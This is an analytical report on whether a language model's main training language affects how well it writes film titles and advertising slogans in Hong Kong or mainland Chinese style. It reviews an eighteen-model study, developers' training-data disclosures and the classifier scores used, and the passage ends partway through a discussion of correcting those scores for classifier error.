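# Does a Language Model's Main Training Language Affect How Well It Writes in a Culture's Style? English-, Chinese- and Cantonese-Oriented Models Compared

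## What are English-, Chinese- and Cantonese-oriented models, and what is culturally specific writing?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most can write in many languages, and researchers often group them by orientation, meaning the language in which they seem strongest. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama are English-oriented, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are Chinese-oriented, and some SenseTime models are Cantonese-oriented. One might expect a model trained mostly on Chinese text to write better for Chinese readers, and one trained on more Cantonese to write better for Hong Kong readers. Better writing here must be culturally specific as well as correct. Culturally specific generation means writing text that readers from a given culture recognise as being in their own style, not just their language.

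The Chinese titles of the American film *Sleepless in Seattle* (1993) show how mainland and Hong Kong writing can differ in style. The mainland title, 西雅图夜未眠 ("Sleepless Night in Seattle"), stays close to the English. The Hong Kong title, 緣份的天空 ("The Sky of Destiny"), leaves out the city and the sleeplessness and emphasizes the romance. Mainland publishers print simplified characters and Hong Kong publishers print traditional ones. Software can easily convert between the two, but the titles would still sound different in the same script.

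*Probing Cultural Awareness in LLMs* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate "aesthetic stylistics", the choice among several correct ways of putting the same content. It also gives two slogans against drink-driving. The mainland one, from 2011, is a balanced instruction: if you drink, don't drive; if you drive, don't drink. The Hong Kong one, from 2024, is a rhyming jingle, 喝得醉醉 撞得碎碎, roughly "Drink drunk, crash to pieces". The paper places style at the top of a pyramid, above cultural facts (such as food and dress), command of the language (including slang and dialects), and social values. A model could know what people in Hong Kong eat and which slang they use, and still write film titles in a mainland style.

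Style in this sense is a tendency across many texts, so a single text may not show it. For example, the film *Mickey 17* has a title meaning "Number 17" in mainland China and one meaning "Mickey 17" in Hong Kong, and nobody could confidently tell which is which from style alone.

### Training language, prompt language and audience

Developers build a language model in two stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its own models, describes both. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from trillions of tokens of raw text, and in the process learns grammar, facts and other patterns in that text. In post-training, the developer turns the pretrained model into an assistant by training it on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better.

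Developers' descriptions suggest that a model's style comes from later training stages as well as the first. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek's engineers used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to produce the example answers for creative writing and role-play, which human annotators then checked. So part of what DeepSeek-V3 learned about writing came from another model's prose. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that Alibaba's Qwen team used a translation model to translate instructions from widely used languages into rarer ones, generated answers in those languages, and checked each answer against the original, with the stated aim of keeping the original's logic and stylistic nuances. That makes sense for a question about chemistry, but it is close to the opposite of what a copywriter would want for a slogan, whose style should change with the audience.

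The main language of the training text, the language of the prompt and the culture for which the model is to write can vary independently. A user can ask Llama, which learned mostly from English, for a Hong Kong film title, and can type the request in English, simplified Chinese or Cantonese. If the title improves when the user switches to Chinese, that shows an effect of the prompt language. It is little evidence of whether Llama would have done better with more Chinese in its training data, which is the question here. In this report, "language effect" means the part of a difference in performance that is due to the main training language, and "model-specific effect" means the part due to anything else about a model or its family, such as its size, the quality of its data or its post-training.

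### Mandarin, Cantonese and two ways of writing

"Chinese" covers several spoken languages. Mandarin is the official spoken language of mainland China. Cantonese is the everyday language of Hong Kong and has more than 85 million speakers worldwide. Mandarin and Cantonese speakers cannot understand each other's language without learning it.

Written Chinese, the standard written language, follows the vocabulary and grammar of Mandarin, and both the mainland and Hong Kong use it for formal purposes. Hong Kong children learn it at school and read it aloud with Cantonese pronunciations. Written Cantonese records spoken Cantonese, with its own words and particles, such as 嘢 for "thing" and 嘅 for the possessive, where Written Chinese has 東西 and 的. *Cantonese Natural Language Processing in the Transformers Era* (Xiang, Liao and Li, 2024) connects the split between the two written forms to a long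 tradition in which all the Chinese languages shared one formal written form, so the differences between them built up in speech and informal writing. Cantonese is normal in chat and on social media, but it also appears in the Legislative Council and in the entertainment and horse-racing pages of newspapers.

This causes problems for a model trained only on Written Chinese. The character 飛 means "to fly" in Written Chinese, but in Hong Kong it also means "ticket", a borrowing of the English word "fare". Xiang and colleagues drew samples of fifty sentences from Cantonese forums, translated them into standard Chinese, and measured how well two models trained on standard Chinese could predict each version. The Cantonese sentences tended to be harder to predict, whichever script they used. More than 30% of their characters did not appear in the translations.

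Written Cantonese is also scarce. News sites, government pages and encyclopaedias mostly use Written Chinese, so written Cantonese is found mainly in forums, reviews and chat, where spelling is unsettled. Xiang and colleagues counted 0.924 billion tokens across three popular Hong Kong forums, which they believed would be the largest social media collection for training a Cantonese model from scratch. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about twenty thousand times as many. Filtering probably makes Cantonese even scarcer in training data. The Qwen team deliberately reduced the share of e-commerce, social media and entertainment pages, which it found repetitive and over-represented on the web, and Meta did the same with arts and entertainment. These are the kinds of pages where one would look for written Cantonese, slogans and film titles.

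Even models with "Cantonese" in their names may have been trained on a good deal of Written Chinese. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *How Well Do LLMs Handle Cantonese?* that the training text of CantoneseBERT, an earlier and much smaller model, included a significant amount of it.

Hong Kong style and written Cantonese are different things. The film title 緣份的天空 uses the Written Chinese particle 的, where written Cantonese would have 嘅. The drink-driving jingle uses 喝 for "drink", where a Cantonese speaker would say 飲. Both texts are recognisably from Hong Kong but contain no distinctively Cantonese words, although many other Hong Kong slogans are full of them. A model could therefore be trained on a great many Cantonese forum posts and learn little about naming films. Researchers also confuse the two. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe some of the prompts in their recognition test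 as Cantonese, but the printed wording is Written Chinese in traditional characters.

### What developers disclose about training languages

A few years ago, published figures on training data clearly supported calling some models English-oriented. *All Languages Matter* (2023), a study of safety across languages, collected these figures. English made up 92.65% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, and Chinese made up 0.10%. For Meta's Llama 2, the shares were 89.70% and 0.13%. Even then, there were no public figures for ChatGPT, so the study used GPT-3's instead.

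Llama 3 remains the clearest case among current families. Meta, announcing the original version in April 2024, put high-quality non-English text at over 5% of more than 15 trillion tokens, spread over more than thirty languages, and warned that it did not expect the same performance in those languages as in English. For the revised version, Llama 3.1, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 8% multilingual tokens, next to roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, and 17% code. A footnote adds that Meta intended the first 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models for use in English. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

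The language mix of Qwen's training data is less clear than the family's reputation suggests. Descriptions of Qwen often repeat the statement that a significant portion of the data is in English and Chinese. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026) quotes it in the entry for Qwen2.5 and credits it to Qwen2. The statement comes from *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which describes the first generation and does not divide the portion between the two languages. Later reports are no more exact. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that supports about thirty languages but gives no shares. The Qwen2.5 report explains how the team balanced subjects, such as science and shopping, but not languages. With Qwen3, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the total rose to 36 trillion tokens and the number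 of languages and dialects rose from 29 to 119.

DeepSeek discloses even less. Its V3 report describes a multilingual corpus that is mostly English and Chinese, and Wang, Jo and Mimno call the company "extremely terse" about its pretraining data. Google's Gemma 3 doesn't fit the scheme well. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which used the model for work on Korean, describes it as covering more than 140 languages with no special focus on any of them, yet Gemma 3 is usually classed as English-oriented. Wang, Yu and colleagues say that SenseTime's models explicitly support Cantonese and have a larger share of Cantonese data, but they give no figure for that share.

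So a Chinese-oriented model may well have been trained on more English than Chinese. The *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) describes a Chinese model trained on 2 trillion tokens, with about twice as much English as Chinese, and attributes this to the higher quality of English web text. *YAYI 2* (2023) describes another, whose training data was 41.5% Chinese. Qwen and DeepSeek drew on the same web and faced the same shortage of good Chinese pages, so a similar balance would not be surprising, though neither company has published its figures.

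The share of Chinese in a training corpus can mislead, because corpora differ so much in size. Chinese makes up a third of Tele-FLM's corpus, or about 0.7 trillion tokens. If only a tenth of Qwen2.5's corpus were Chinese, it would still contain more than twice as much Chinese text. More data doesn't always produce a better model, either. When Yang and colleagues relaxed their quality filter and let the Qwen2 dataset grow from 7 to 12 trillion tokens, the resulting model was not significantly better.

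When developers don't disclose what languages a model was trained on, some researchers look for clues in its tokenizer, the fixed vocabulary it uses to cut up text, because that vocabulary reflects the text it was built from. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) applied this method to Llama 3 and found that Meta had taken OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and added 27,744 entries, built from text that was 48.5% non-English. That is nearly ten times the non-English share Meta reported for the training data at launch. A tokenizer evidently shows which languages a developer wanted to serve, but it is a poor guide to the mix of languages in the training data. The first Qwen also started from the same OpenAI vocabulary and added Chinese words and characters, so the "English" and "Chinese" families are less separate in their origins than the labels imply.

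Researchers also use the labels to refer to both ability and training data. Wang, Yu and colleagues first sort their models by "relatively stronger languages", but elsewhere describe the same groups as models trained primarily on those languages, and neither description is a measurement. "Relatively" compares a model's ability in one language with its own ability in others, so rivals may still do better in that language. On school mathematics problems in Cantonese, Jiang and colleagues found that SenseTime's SenseChat-5 answered 77.5% correctly without worked examples, compared with 83.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and 83.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

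The labels are rough, but they correspond to a real difference in how well models read Chinese. Wang, Jo and Mimno compared six Chinese-developed and four Western-developed models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 21 language varieties. One of their measures, information parity, compares how well a model predicts the same sentences in English and in another language. It divides the model's total surprisal (how improbable the text is under the model) for the English version by its total for the other version, so a higher value means the model handles the other language more nearly as well as English. The two groups' average scores across languages had a correlation of about 0.93, and both groups did well on French and German and badly on Uyghur. The clear exception was Mandarin, where the Chinese-developed models did better. They also had an edge in Cantonese. These results don't show whether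 the advantage carries over to writing.

### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that a model imitates a culture's style better when it has trained on more text from that culture. It learns style along with grammar, from millions of examples of how people title films, sell insurance and make jokes. If so, Chinese-oriented models as a group should beat English-oriented ones at mainland style, and Cantonese-oriented models should do best at Hong Kong style. A model trained heavily on mainland text should also gain more on mainland titles than on Hong Kong ones, whereas greater general skill would improve both.

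The rival hypothesis is that the particular model matters. On this view, every large model has by now been trained on enough Chinese to write it fluently, and the quality of its titles depends on its size, its generation, the quality of its data and, above all, its post-training. Scores should therefore vary as much among models with the same orientation as between orientations. For example, Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all with the same label, and the large ones should write noticeably better than the small ones. A strong English-oriented model should also match a strong Chinese-oriented one. Wang, Yu and colleagues, who tested eighteen models, lean towards this view.

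Earlier reading tests give the second hypothesis some support. Wang, Jo and Mimno found that, before post-training, the Chinese-developed models did better on multiple-choice comprehension questions in almost every language. After post-training, the two groups were about level, except in Mandarin, where the Chinese models kept their lead. Llama 3 gained most, with a median rise of 25% over its pretrained version. The same pretraining can thus lead to quite different performance depending on the post-training, though, as in Mandarin, post-training does not always erase earlier differences.

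Both hypotheses can be partly true, and the dispute is over how much each contributes. Their predictions differ most when a developer trains an existing model on a large amount of additional Cantonese text without changing its size or design. The model's Hong Kong titles should become more like real ones if language matters, but should stay much the same if the particular model matters, even if its Cantonese improves.

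## What did the direct comparison of eighteen models find?

Wang, Yu and colleagues published their comparison in May 2026. They collected real film titles and advertising slogans from Hong Kong and mainland China, tested whether models could tell the two styles apart, and then asked the models to write in each style. Their collection, C4STYLI, contains the Hong Kong and mainland titles of 1,530 films, along with 1,976 slogans from Hong Kong and 861 from the mainland.

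Chinese titles departed further from the English originals in Hong Kong than on the mainland, averaging 0.617 and 0.447 respectively on the researchers' measure. Hong Kong titles also tended to be more emotional than the originals, while mainland titles stayed closer to them in tone, though this gap has recently shown signs of narrowing. In slogans, English made up 12.36% of the words in Hong Kong and 1.47% on the mainland, and Hong Kong's share was higher in every period the researchers studied.

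### Can the models recognise the styles?

In the recognition task, a model read a title or slogan and decided which region's style it was closer to. The researchers set aside 520 films and 550 slogans for this. Each title came with the film's English title and a plot summary, and each slogan with the brand name, some product information and the year. In the prompt for titles, the researchers told the model not to go by whether the characters were simplified or traditional, because they had deliberately mixed them up.

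The prompts also described both styles. In these descriptions, for example, mainland titles tend to be nearly word-for-word translations, while Hong Kong titles are often heavily rewritten, and Hong Kong slogans are colloquial and often use Cantonese expressions, English words and puns. The task therefore measured how well a model could apply a description as well as what it had learned in training.

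The researchers ran every model with four versions of the prompt, in simplified or traditional characters and with or without three worked examples, and averaged the results. Two people did the same task for comparison. Averaging the models' accuracy within each orientation gives these figures:

| Group | Film titles | Slogans |
|---|---|---|
| English-oriented (7 entries) | 60.8% | 74.4% |
| Chinese-oriented (9 entries) | 68.9% | 77.0% |
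| Cantonese-oriented (2 entries) | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| Humans | 89.7% | 93.3% |

Guessing would get about 50% of titles right, but always answering "mainland" would get about 60% of slogans right. Most slogans in the collection are from Hong Kong, but the published scores imply that about 60% of those in the test were from the mainland. SenseTime's SenseChat-5-Cantonese came close to always answering "mainland" on slogans. It recognised all of the mainland slogans but only 16.4% of the Hong Kong ones, and its overall accuracy of 58.6% is why the Cantonese-oriented group did so badly on slogans. Google's Gemma-3-12B had the same problem with titles, recognising 99.1% of the mainland ones and 8.3% of the Hong Kong ones.

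Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that models trained mainly on Chinese generally recognise the styles better than models trained mainly on English, and that access to Chinese text probably helps. They see no such benefit from Cantonese. The possible reasons they list include the small amount of Cantonese text available, the differences between written and spoken Cantonese, and noisier labels.

On titles, the Chinese-oriented models still did better than English-oriented models of similar size. Llama-3-8B scored 53.5%, against 59.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 66.1% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B scored 62.4% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 79.9%, the best result of any model. But size made a bigger difference than orientation. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on titles rose by 20 percentage points from the smallest model tested to the largest, while the gap between the English- and Chinese-oriented averages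 was 8 points. OpenAI's o4-mini, at 70.1%, also beat seven of the nine Chinese-oriented entries.

The reasons the models had to give for their answers help explain their mistakes. With titles, they often relied on a single rule, that literal translations come from the mainland and free ones from Hong Kong. One model mistook the Hong Kong title of *Ready Player One*, 挑戰者1號 ("Challenger No. 1"), for a mainland title. It is a fairly free translation, but short and plain. The researchers call the rule a stereotype, but their prompts included much the same rule, so the models may partly have been following the prompts.

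Some judgements were also unstable. The Hong Kong title of the film *Alpha* is 馴狼紀 ("Taming the Wolf"). One model classified this title as a creative Hong Kong adaptation when the prompt was in simplified characters, but as a literal translation when the prompt was in traditional characters.

In slogans, the models missed humour and rhetoric that did not fit the playful, chatty style they associated with Hong Kong. A 2025 Hong Kong advertisement for an investment fund reads 進退之間,如何攻守兼利? (roughly "Between advance and retreat, how can one gain in both attack and defence?"). This mildly humorous use of military language for personal finance is common in Hong Kong advertising, but all the models classified slogans of this kind as mainland ones. Even people found a few of the texts, 17 titles and 30 slogans, hard to place.

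The wording of the prompt usually mattered less than the choice of model. Accuracy differed by an average of 3.9 percentage points between prompt versions, and most models did best with simplified characters and no examples. The largest difference was 11.0 points, for SenseChat-5-Cantonese on slogans.

### Can the models write in the styles?

For the generation task, the researchers gave each model a film's English title and an English plot summary, and asked for a Chinese title in either the Hong Kong or the mainland style. For slogans, they gave the brand name, product information, year and region. They left out worked examples because some models had relied on them too heavily.

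The prompts otherwise resembled those of the recognition task. They probably kept the descriptions of the two styles. If so, a model could do fairly well by following instructions, which would tend to hide differences in what the models had learned about Hong Kong and the mainland from their training data.

The eighteen models wrote too many titles and slogans for the two regions for a few people to read, so the researchers trained one classifier for titles and another for slogans. They ran the texts through Qwen3-8B and took its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token, from the third- and fourth-last layers. They averaged these over the whole text, and a small neural network learned to predict from the averages whether a text was in Hong Kong or mainland style. It was right 82.13% of the time for titles and 89.73% for slogans.

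The target-style score is the percentage of a model's texts that the classifier assigned to the region the researchers had asked for. These are the scores for all eighteen entries:

| Orientation | Model | Titles, Hong Kong (%) | Titles, mainland (%) | Slogans, Hong Kong (%) | Slogans, mainland (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | o4-mini | 82.9 | 81.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| English | GPT-4.1 | 93.6 | 73.2 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
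| English | Llama-3-8B | 74.3 | 36.5 | 44.8 | 67.5 |
| English | Llama-3-70B | 78.6 | 44.1 | 43.2 | 69.1 |
| English | Gemma-3-4B | 82.8 | 21.5 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| English | Gemma-3-12B | 79.6 | 72.2 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| English | Gemma-3-27B | 81.3 | 68.9 | 70.2 | 62.1 |
| Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.4 | 77.6 | 64.9 | 63.0 |
| Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.2 (Thinking) | 88.6 | 81.4 | 53.6 | 64.3 |
| Chinese | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
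| Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 85.8 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 64.1 |
| Chinese | Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9 | 76.1 | 48.9 | 64.1 |
| Chinese | Qwen2.5-72B | 84.4 | 79.3 | 52.5 | 61.0 |
| Chinese | Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 72.1 | 42.8 | 63.3 |
| Chinese | Qwen3-14B | 76.3 | 78.9 | 48.2 | 61.4 |
| Chinese | Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 69.2 | 49.0 | 60.9 |
| Cantonese | SenseChat-5-Cantonese | 70.2 | 57.6 | 46.8 | 60.0 |
| Cantonese | SenseNova-V6.5-Turbo | 83.1 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 62.1 |

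A high score for one region shows that a model can adapt its style only if its score for the other region is also high. Gemma-3-4B scored 82.8% on Hong Kong titles, about as high as o4-mini, but only 21.5% on mainland titles. The classifier assigned the other 78.5% of those to Hong Kong, so the model wrote in roughly the same style whichever one the researchers requested. o4-mini scored over 80% on both, so it evidently changed its style.

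Most models did much better with titles than with slogans. Eleven of the eighteen scored above 80% on Hong Kong titles, but none did on slogans for either region. Many hardly changed their slogans from one region to the other. For example, the classifier assigned 42.8% of Qwen3-8B's slogans to Hong Kong when the researchers asked for Hong Kong slogans, and 36.7% when they asked for mainland ones.

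Seventeen of the eighteen models scored higher on Hong Kong titles than on mainland titles, but fifteen scored higher on mainland slogans than on Hong Kong slogans. In the recognition task, models similarly tended to mistake mainland titles for Hong Kong ones and Hong Kong slogans for mainland ones.

For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, wrote titles for the American film *Materialists* (2025), about a New York matchmaker torn between two men. Its mainland title was 物质主义者, a literal translation. Its Hong Kong title was 紐約愛情選擇題, "A New York Love Dilemma", which drops the original wording and draws on the plot. The real mainland and Hong Kong titles of *Sleepless in Seattle* differ in much the same way.

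The slogans were weaker. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that the model often put the words "Hong Kong" into a slogan in place of local wit. For the insurer China Life, its mainland slogan was about safeguarding the customer's peace for a lifetime. Its Hong Kong slogan, 中國人壽,守護香港每一家 ("China Life, protecting every family in Hong Kong"), was just as solemn, with the city's name added.

Human annotators also judged a random sample of 240 titles and 240 slogans from each of three models: GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode. One annotator from Hong Kong and one from the mainland labelled each text as closer to Hong Kong style, closer to mainland style, or neither, and a third person settled disagreements. Agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.776 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

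The human check covered 1,440 texts, but only one English-oriented model and two Chinese-oriented ones. Annotators judged no texts by Cantonese-oriented models, Llama or Gemma, so the comparison between orientations depends almost entirely on the classifiers.

### Recognising a style and producing it

Several models' skill at recognising a style did not match their skill at writing in it. Qwen2.5-32B recognised slogans best, with 83.1% accuracy, but fewer than half of its own Hong Kong slogans passed as Hong Kong style. Gemma-3-4B recognised only 69.1% of slogans but had one of the highest scores for writing Hong Kong ones. GPT-4.1 recognised 68.5% of titles, well behind Qwen2.5-72B, but wrote the most convincing Hong Kong titles of any model.

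Wang, Yu and colleagues call recognition and production "decoupled". Their explanation is that slogans are easier to recognize than titles but harder to imitate because they are longer and richer in style. A title is only a few characters long, so it is easy to write but gives a reader few clues.

The word "decoupled" describes recognition and writing better for slogans than for titles. Across the eighteen entries, accuracy at recognising titles correlates at about 0.77 with the average of the two scores for writing them, while the correlation for slogans is only about 0.40. Models that recognised titles well usually wrote them well too, with exceptions such as GPT-4.1. These correlations are only a rough guide because they come from a small number of models, many of them closely related.

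*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in the translation of culturally specific items, a task close to retitling a film. Models often recognised the relevant cultural knowledge but failed to use it correctly in their translations.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) examined the hidden states of eighteen open models as they handled figures from different mythologies. The hidden states clearly distinguished the cultures, but in their answers the models reliably named Zeus, Jupiter and Thor and were much less consistent with the corresponding figures from Finnish, Slavic, Egyptian or Chinese mythology.

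*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models on the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Llama 3.3 70B answered 99.0% of the basic multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 46.1% of the hardest type. The paper attributes this gap to the difference between matching patterns and generating culturally authentic answers. But the question types also differed in language, and every model did significantly worse on the basic questions in Igbo than in English, so weak Igbo may explain part of the drop.

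These three papers are about cultural knowledge, not style, but they make it plausible that training on more Chinese text could help a model recognise a Chinese style without making it much better at writing in it.

### Did the main training language make a difference?

Wang, Yu and colleagues call the effect of a model's main training language on generation "inconclusive". They describe the differences in performance as "largely model-specific rather than language-specific", since English-, Chinese- and Cantonese-oriented models can reach similar scores. On recognition, however, they see an advantage for Chinese-oriented models, though not for Cantonese-oriented ones.

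They reached both conclusions by reading the tables, without fitting a statistical model to separate the effect of language from that of size, developer or generation. Their statement on generation also combines two different claims. "Inconclusive" means that the data do not settle the matter, whereas "largely model-specific" is a positive finding about where the differences come from, and it would need more support than a reading of the tables.

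Still, their conclusion is understandable, because an English-oriented model has the highest score in every column of the generation table: GPT-4.1 for Hong Kong titles, o4-mini for mainland titles, Gemma-3-27B for Hong Kong slogans and Llama-3-70B for mainland slogans. (Llama's lead is not very impressive, because it wrote in a mainland style too often, even when the researchers wanted Hong Kong slogans.) If training on Chinese were decisive, DeepSeek or Qwen should have come top at least once, especially on mainland titles.

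Models with the same label could score very differently. On mainland titles, Gemma-3-12B scored 50 points more than Gemma-3-4B. Two of the eighteen entries are DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode. Turning that mode on lowered its score for Hong Kong slogans from 64.9% to 53.6%, even though the language of its training data was the same.

Some of the scores, however, are consistent with an effect of training language. The three lowest scores for mainland titles all came from English-oriented models, Gemma-3-4B (21.5%) and the two Llamas (36.5% and 44.1%). No Chinese-oriented model scored below 54.7%. Llama 3 is also the model family with the best-documented shortage of non-English training text, so one would expect a language effect to appear there.

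But Llama 3 is also old. Wang, Yu and colleagues list a knowledge cutoff of March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter version and December 2023 for the larger one, while Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. Gemma-3-4B is the smallest model in the comparison. Age, size and training language could each explain the low scores, and the table alone is not enough to separate their effects.

### How Cantonese are the Cantonese-oriented models?

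The conclusions about Cantonese are less well supported than those about Chinese, because the Cantonese-oriented group has only two models, both from SenseTime. Any weakness in that company's methods would look like a weakness of Cantonese training. It is also doubtful whether both models belong in the group.

SenseChat-5-Cantonese is clearly a Cantonese-oriented model. SenseTime launched it in 2024 as a product tailored to Hong Kong, with a good understanding of the city's slang and culture. But it seems to have been adapted from a Chinese model rather than trained on Cantonese from the start. Yicai's *Chinese AI Firm SenseTime Debuts Cantonese Version of LLM* describes it as a version of SenseNova 5.0, released that April. A SenseTime vice president told Yicai that planning for the Cantonese version began only after that release, and by 29 May business customers could use it.

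SenseTime has disclosed some information about the sources of its Cantonese data, but not the amount. Hu (2024) reports in *Hong Kong's domestic AI models tackle unique demands of Cantonese* that the company generated some of the data artificially, bought some, and recorded hundreds of its local employees speaking Cantonese. Recordings of speech, like forum posts, probably teach a model little about naming films.

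The case for calling SenseNova-V6.5-Turbo Cantonese-oriented is much weaker. When SenseTime (2025) launched the V6.5 series in July 2025, it advertised better reasoning with images and text, lower costs and tools for office work, but did not mention Cantonese. In January 2026, SenseTime (2026) promoted another model in the series, V6.5 Pro, by citing its first-place ranking in China on a Chinese-language test of image understanding.

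SenseTime has given its Cantonese products their own names. In November 2024, SenseTime (2024) was offering Hong Kong businesses a "SenseNova Cantonese Large Model". In June 2025, a month before the launch of V6.5, SenseTime (2025) released a new version of its Cantonese assistant app, Sensechat. The company had built the app on SenseNova V6, which it called a general-purpose model. The app's new audio and video calls worked in Mandarin at first, with Cantonese to follow.

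Judging by SenseTime's descriptions, SenseNova V6.5 is a general Chinese model from a developer that also makes Cantonese products. It would fit at least as well in the Chinese-oriented group, although it may well have been trained on more Cantonese than its competitors, as Wang, Yu and colleagues say of SenseTime's models in general.

That would leave SenseChat-5-Cantonese as the only Cantonese-oriented model. Its score of 70.2% for Hong Kong titles is the second lowest, and it recognised Hong Kong slogans less often than any other model. It may also be unusually sensitive to how researchers test it. *HKCanto-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of Cantonese and Hong Kong culture, includes questions on local language and expressions. SenseChat answered 61.4% of these correctly without worked examples and 79.6% with five, which was the best result of any model given examples but below the human score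 of 85.8%. Wang, Yu and colleagues gave no examples in their generation task, so their results may understate SenseChat's ability. A single model from 2024, tested in one way, is very little evidence about whether training on Cantonese helps a model write for Hong Kong.

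## Do the automatic scores measure cultural style?

Nearly all the evidence on how the eighteen models write comes from two classifiers, one for film titles and one for slogans. Their scores are useful for judging the effect of training language only if the classifiers detect what readers in Hong Kong and on the mainland would recognise as style, and do so equally well for every model.

### How the classifiers work

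Wang and colleagues built both classifiers on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, which is also one of the eighteen models in the comparison. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens, so each title or slogan became a list of numbers of the same length, however long the text was. They then trained small networks to predict the region from these lists, using the real titles of 1,010 films and 2,287 real slogans, and left Qwen3-8B unchanged.

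The classifiers were 82.13% accurate on titles and 89.73% accurate on slogans, presumably measured on real texts held back from training. They were less accurate than people were in the recognition task, but much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was when asked directly (66.1% and 70.7%). The model's hidden states evidently contain a good deal of information about regional style that its answers don't reflect.

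Averaging over tokens can blur word order. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compares the averaged states of ordinary text with those of the same text after shuffling. For T5, an older language model, the similarity (where 1 means identical) was 0.906 after shuffling blocks of eight words and 0.729 after shuffling individual words. The averaged states of GPT-2, which like Qwen predicts text from left to right, changed less. The rhyme in 喝得醉醉 撞得碎碎 depends on word order, and a classifier that uses averaged states may miss much of that order.

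### Separating skill from a lean towards one label

A target-style score mixes a model's ability to change its style with any general tendency of its texts to get one label. Youden's index, which comes from medical testing, separates the two. It is the sum of the Hong Kong and mainland scores minus 100. This equals the percentage of texts labelled Hong Kong when the researchers ask for Hong Kong style, minus the percentage labelled Hong Kong when they ask for mainland style. A model that writes the same way in both cases scores 0, and one whose texts always get the requested label scores 100.

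For titles, Gemma-3-4B hardly changed its style between the two requests, and its index is 82.8 + 21.5 − 100, or 4.3. GPT-4.1 scored 93.6% and 73.2%, so its index is 66.8.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same index for choosing automatic judges, because plain accuracy depends on how common each class is in the test. Here it describes the writers rather than the judges. The values below are calculated from the published scores. The "labelled HK" columns average over the two requests, so 50% would mean no lean either way.

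| Model | Titles: index | Titles labelled HK | Slogans: index | Slogans labelled HK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Thinking) | 70.0 | 54% | 17.9 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0 | 56% | 27.9 | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.8 | 60% | 20.6 | 49% |
| o4-mini | 64.6 | 51% | 14.4 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.7 | 53% | 13.5 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0 | 54% | 13.0 | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 | 49% | 9.6 | 43% |
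| Qwen3-32B | 52.3 | 57% | 9.9 | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.8 | 54% | 18.8 | 49% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.2 | 56% | 32.3 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.1 | 51% | 6.1 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5 | 66% | 10.6 | 41% |
| SenseNova-V6.5-Turbo | 40.2 | 63% | 12.3 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8 | 52% | 16.9 | 48% |
| SenseChat-5-Cantonese | 27.8 | 56% | 6.8 | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B | 22.7 | 67% | 12.3 | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.8 | 69% | 12.3 | 39% |
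| Gemma-3-4B | 4.3 | 81% | 25.1 | 51% |

English-oriented models led every column of the original score table, but on the index, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode leads on titles. GPT-4.1's very high score for Hong Kong titles came partly from a tendency towards the Hong Kong label. Llama-3-70B's lead on mainland slogans disappears because, across both requests combined, its slogans got the mainland label more often than any other model's. Only Gemma-3-27B's lead on Hong Kong slogans remains.

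The index does not suit every purpose. A Hong Kong distributor does not need mainland titles, and would not mind if a model wrote everything in a Hong Kong style. But a high score in the Hong Kong column alone can't show that a model writes well in that style, since the classifier might also label titles with no particular style as Hong Kong.

### How do the models compare with real texts?

Even a perfect imitator would score below 100 on the index, because the classifiers also make mistakes on real texts. Each film in the collection has one Hong Kong title and one mainland title, so an accuracy of 82.13% corresponds to an index of 2 × 82.13 − 100, or about 64, however the errors divide between the regions. The same formula gives about 79 for slogans, but only if the classifier is equally accurate on both regions. Because the collection has more than twice as many slogans from Hong Kong as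 from the mainland, the index could be anywhere between about 66 and 85, depending on how the errors divide.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula for correcting a score for such errors. Let *h* be the share of true Hong Kong texts that the classifier labels correctly, and *m* the share of true mainland texts. Then:

true Hong Kong share = (observed Hong Kong share + *m* − 1) / (*h* + *m* − 1)

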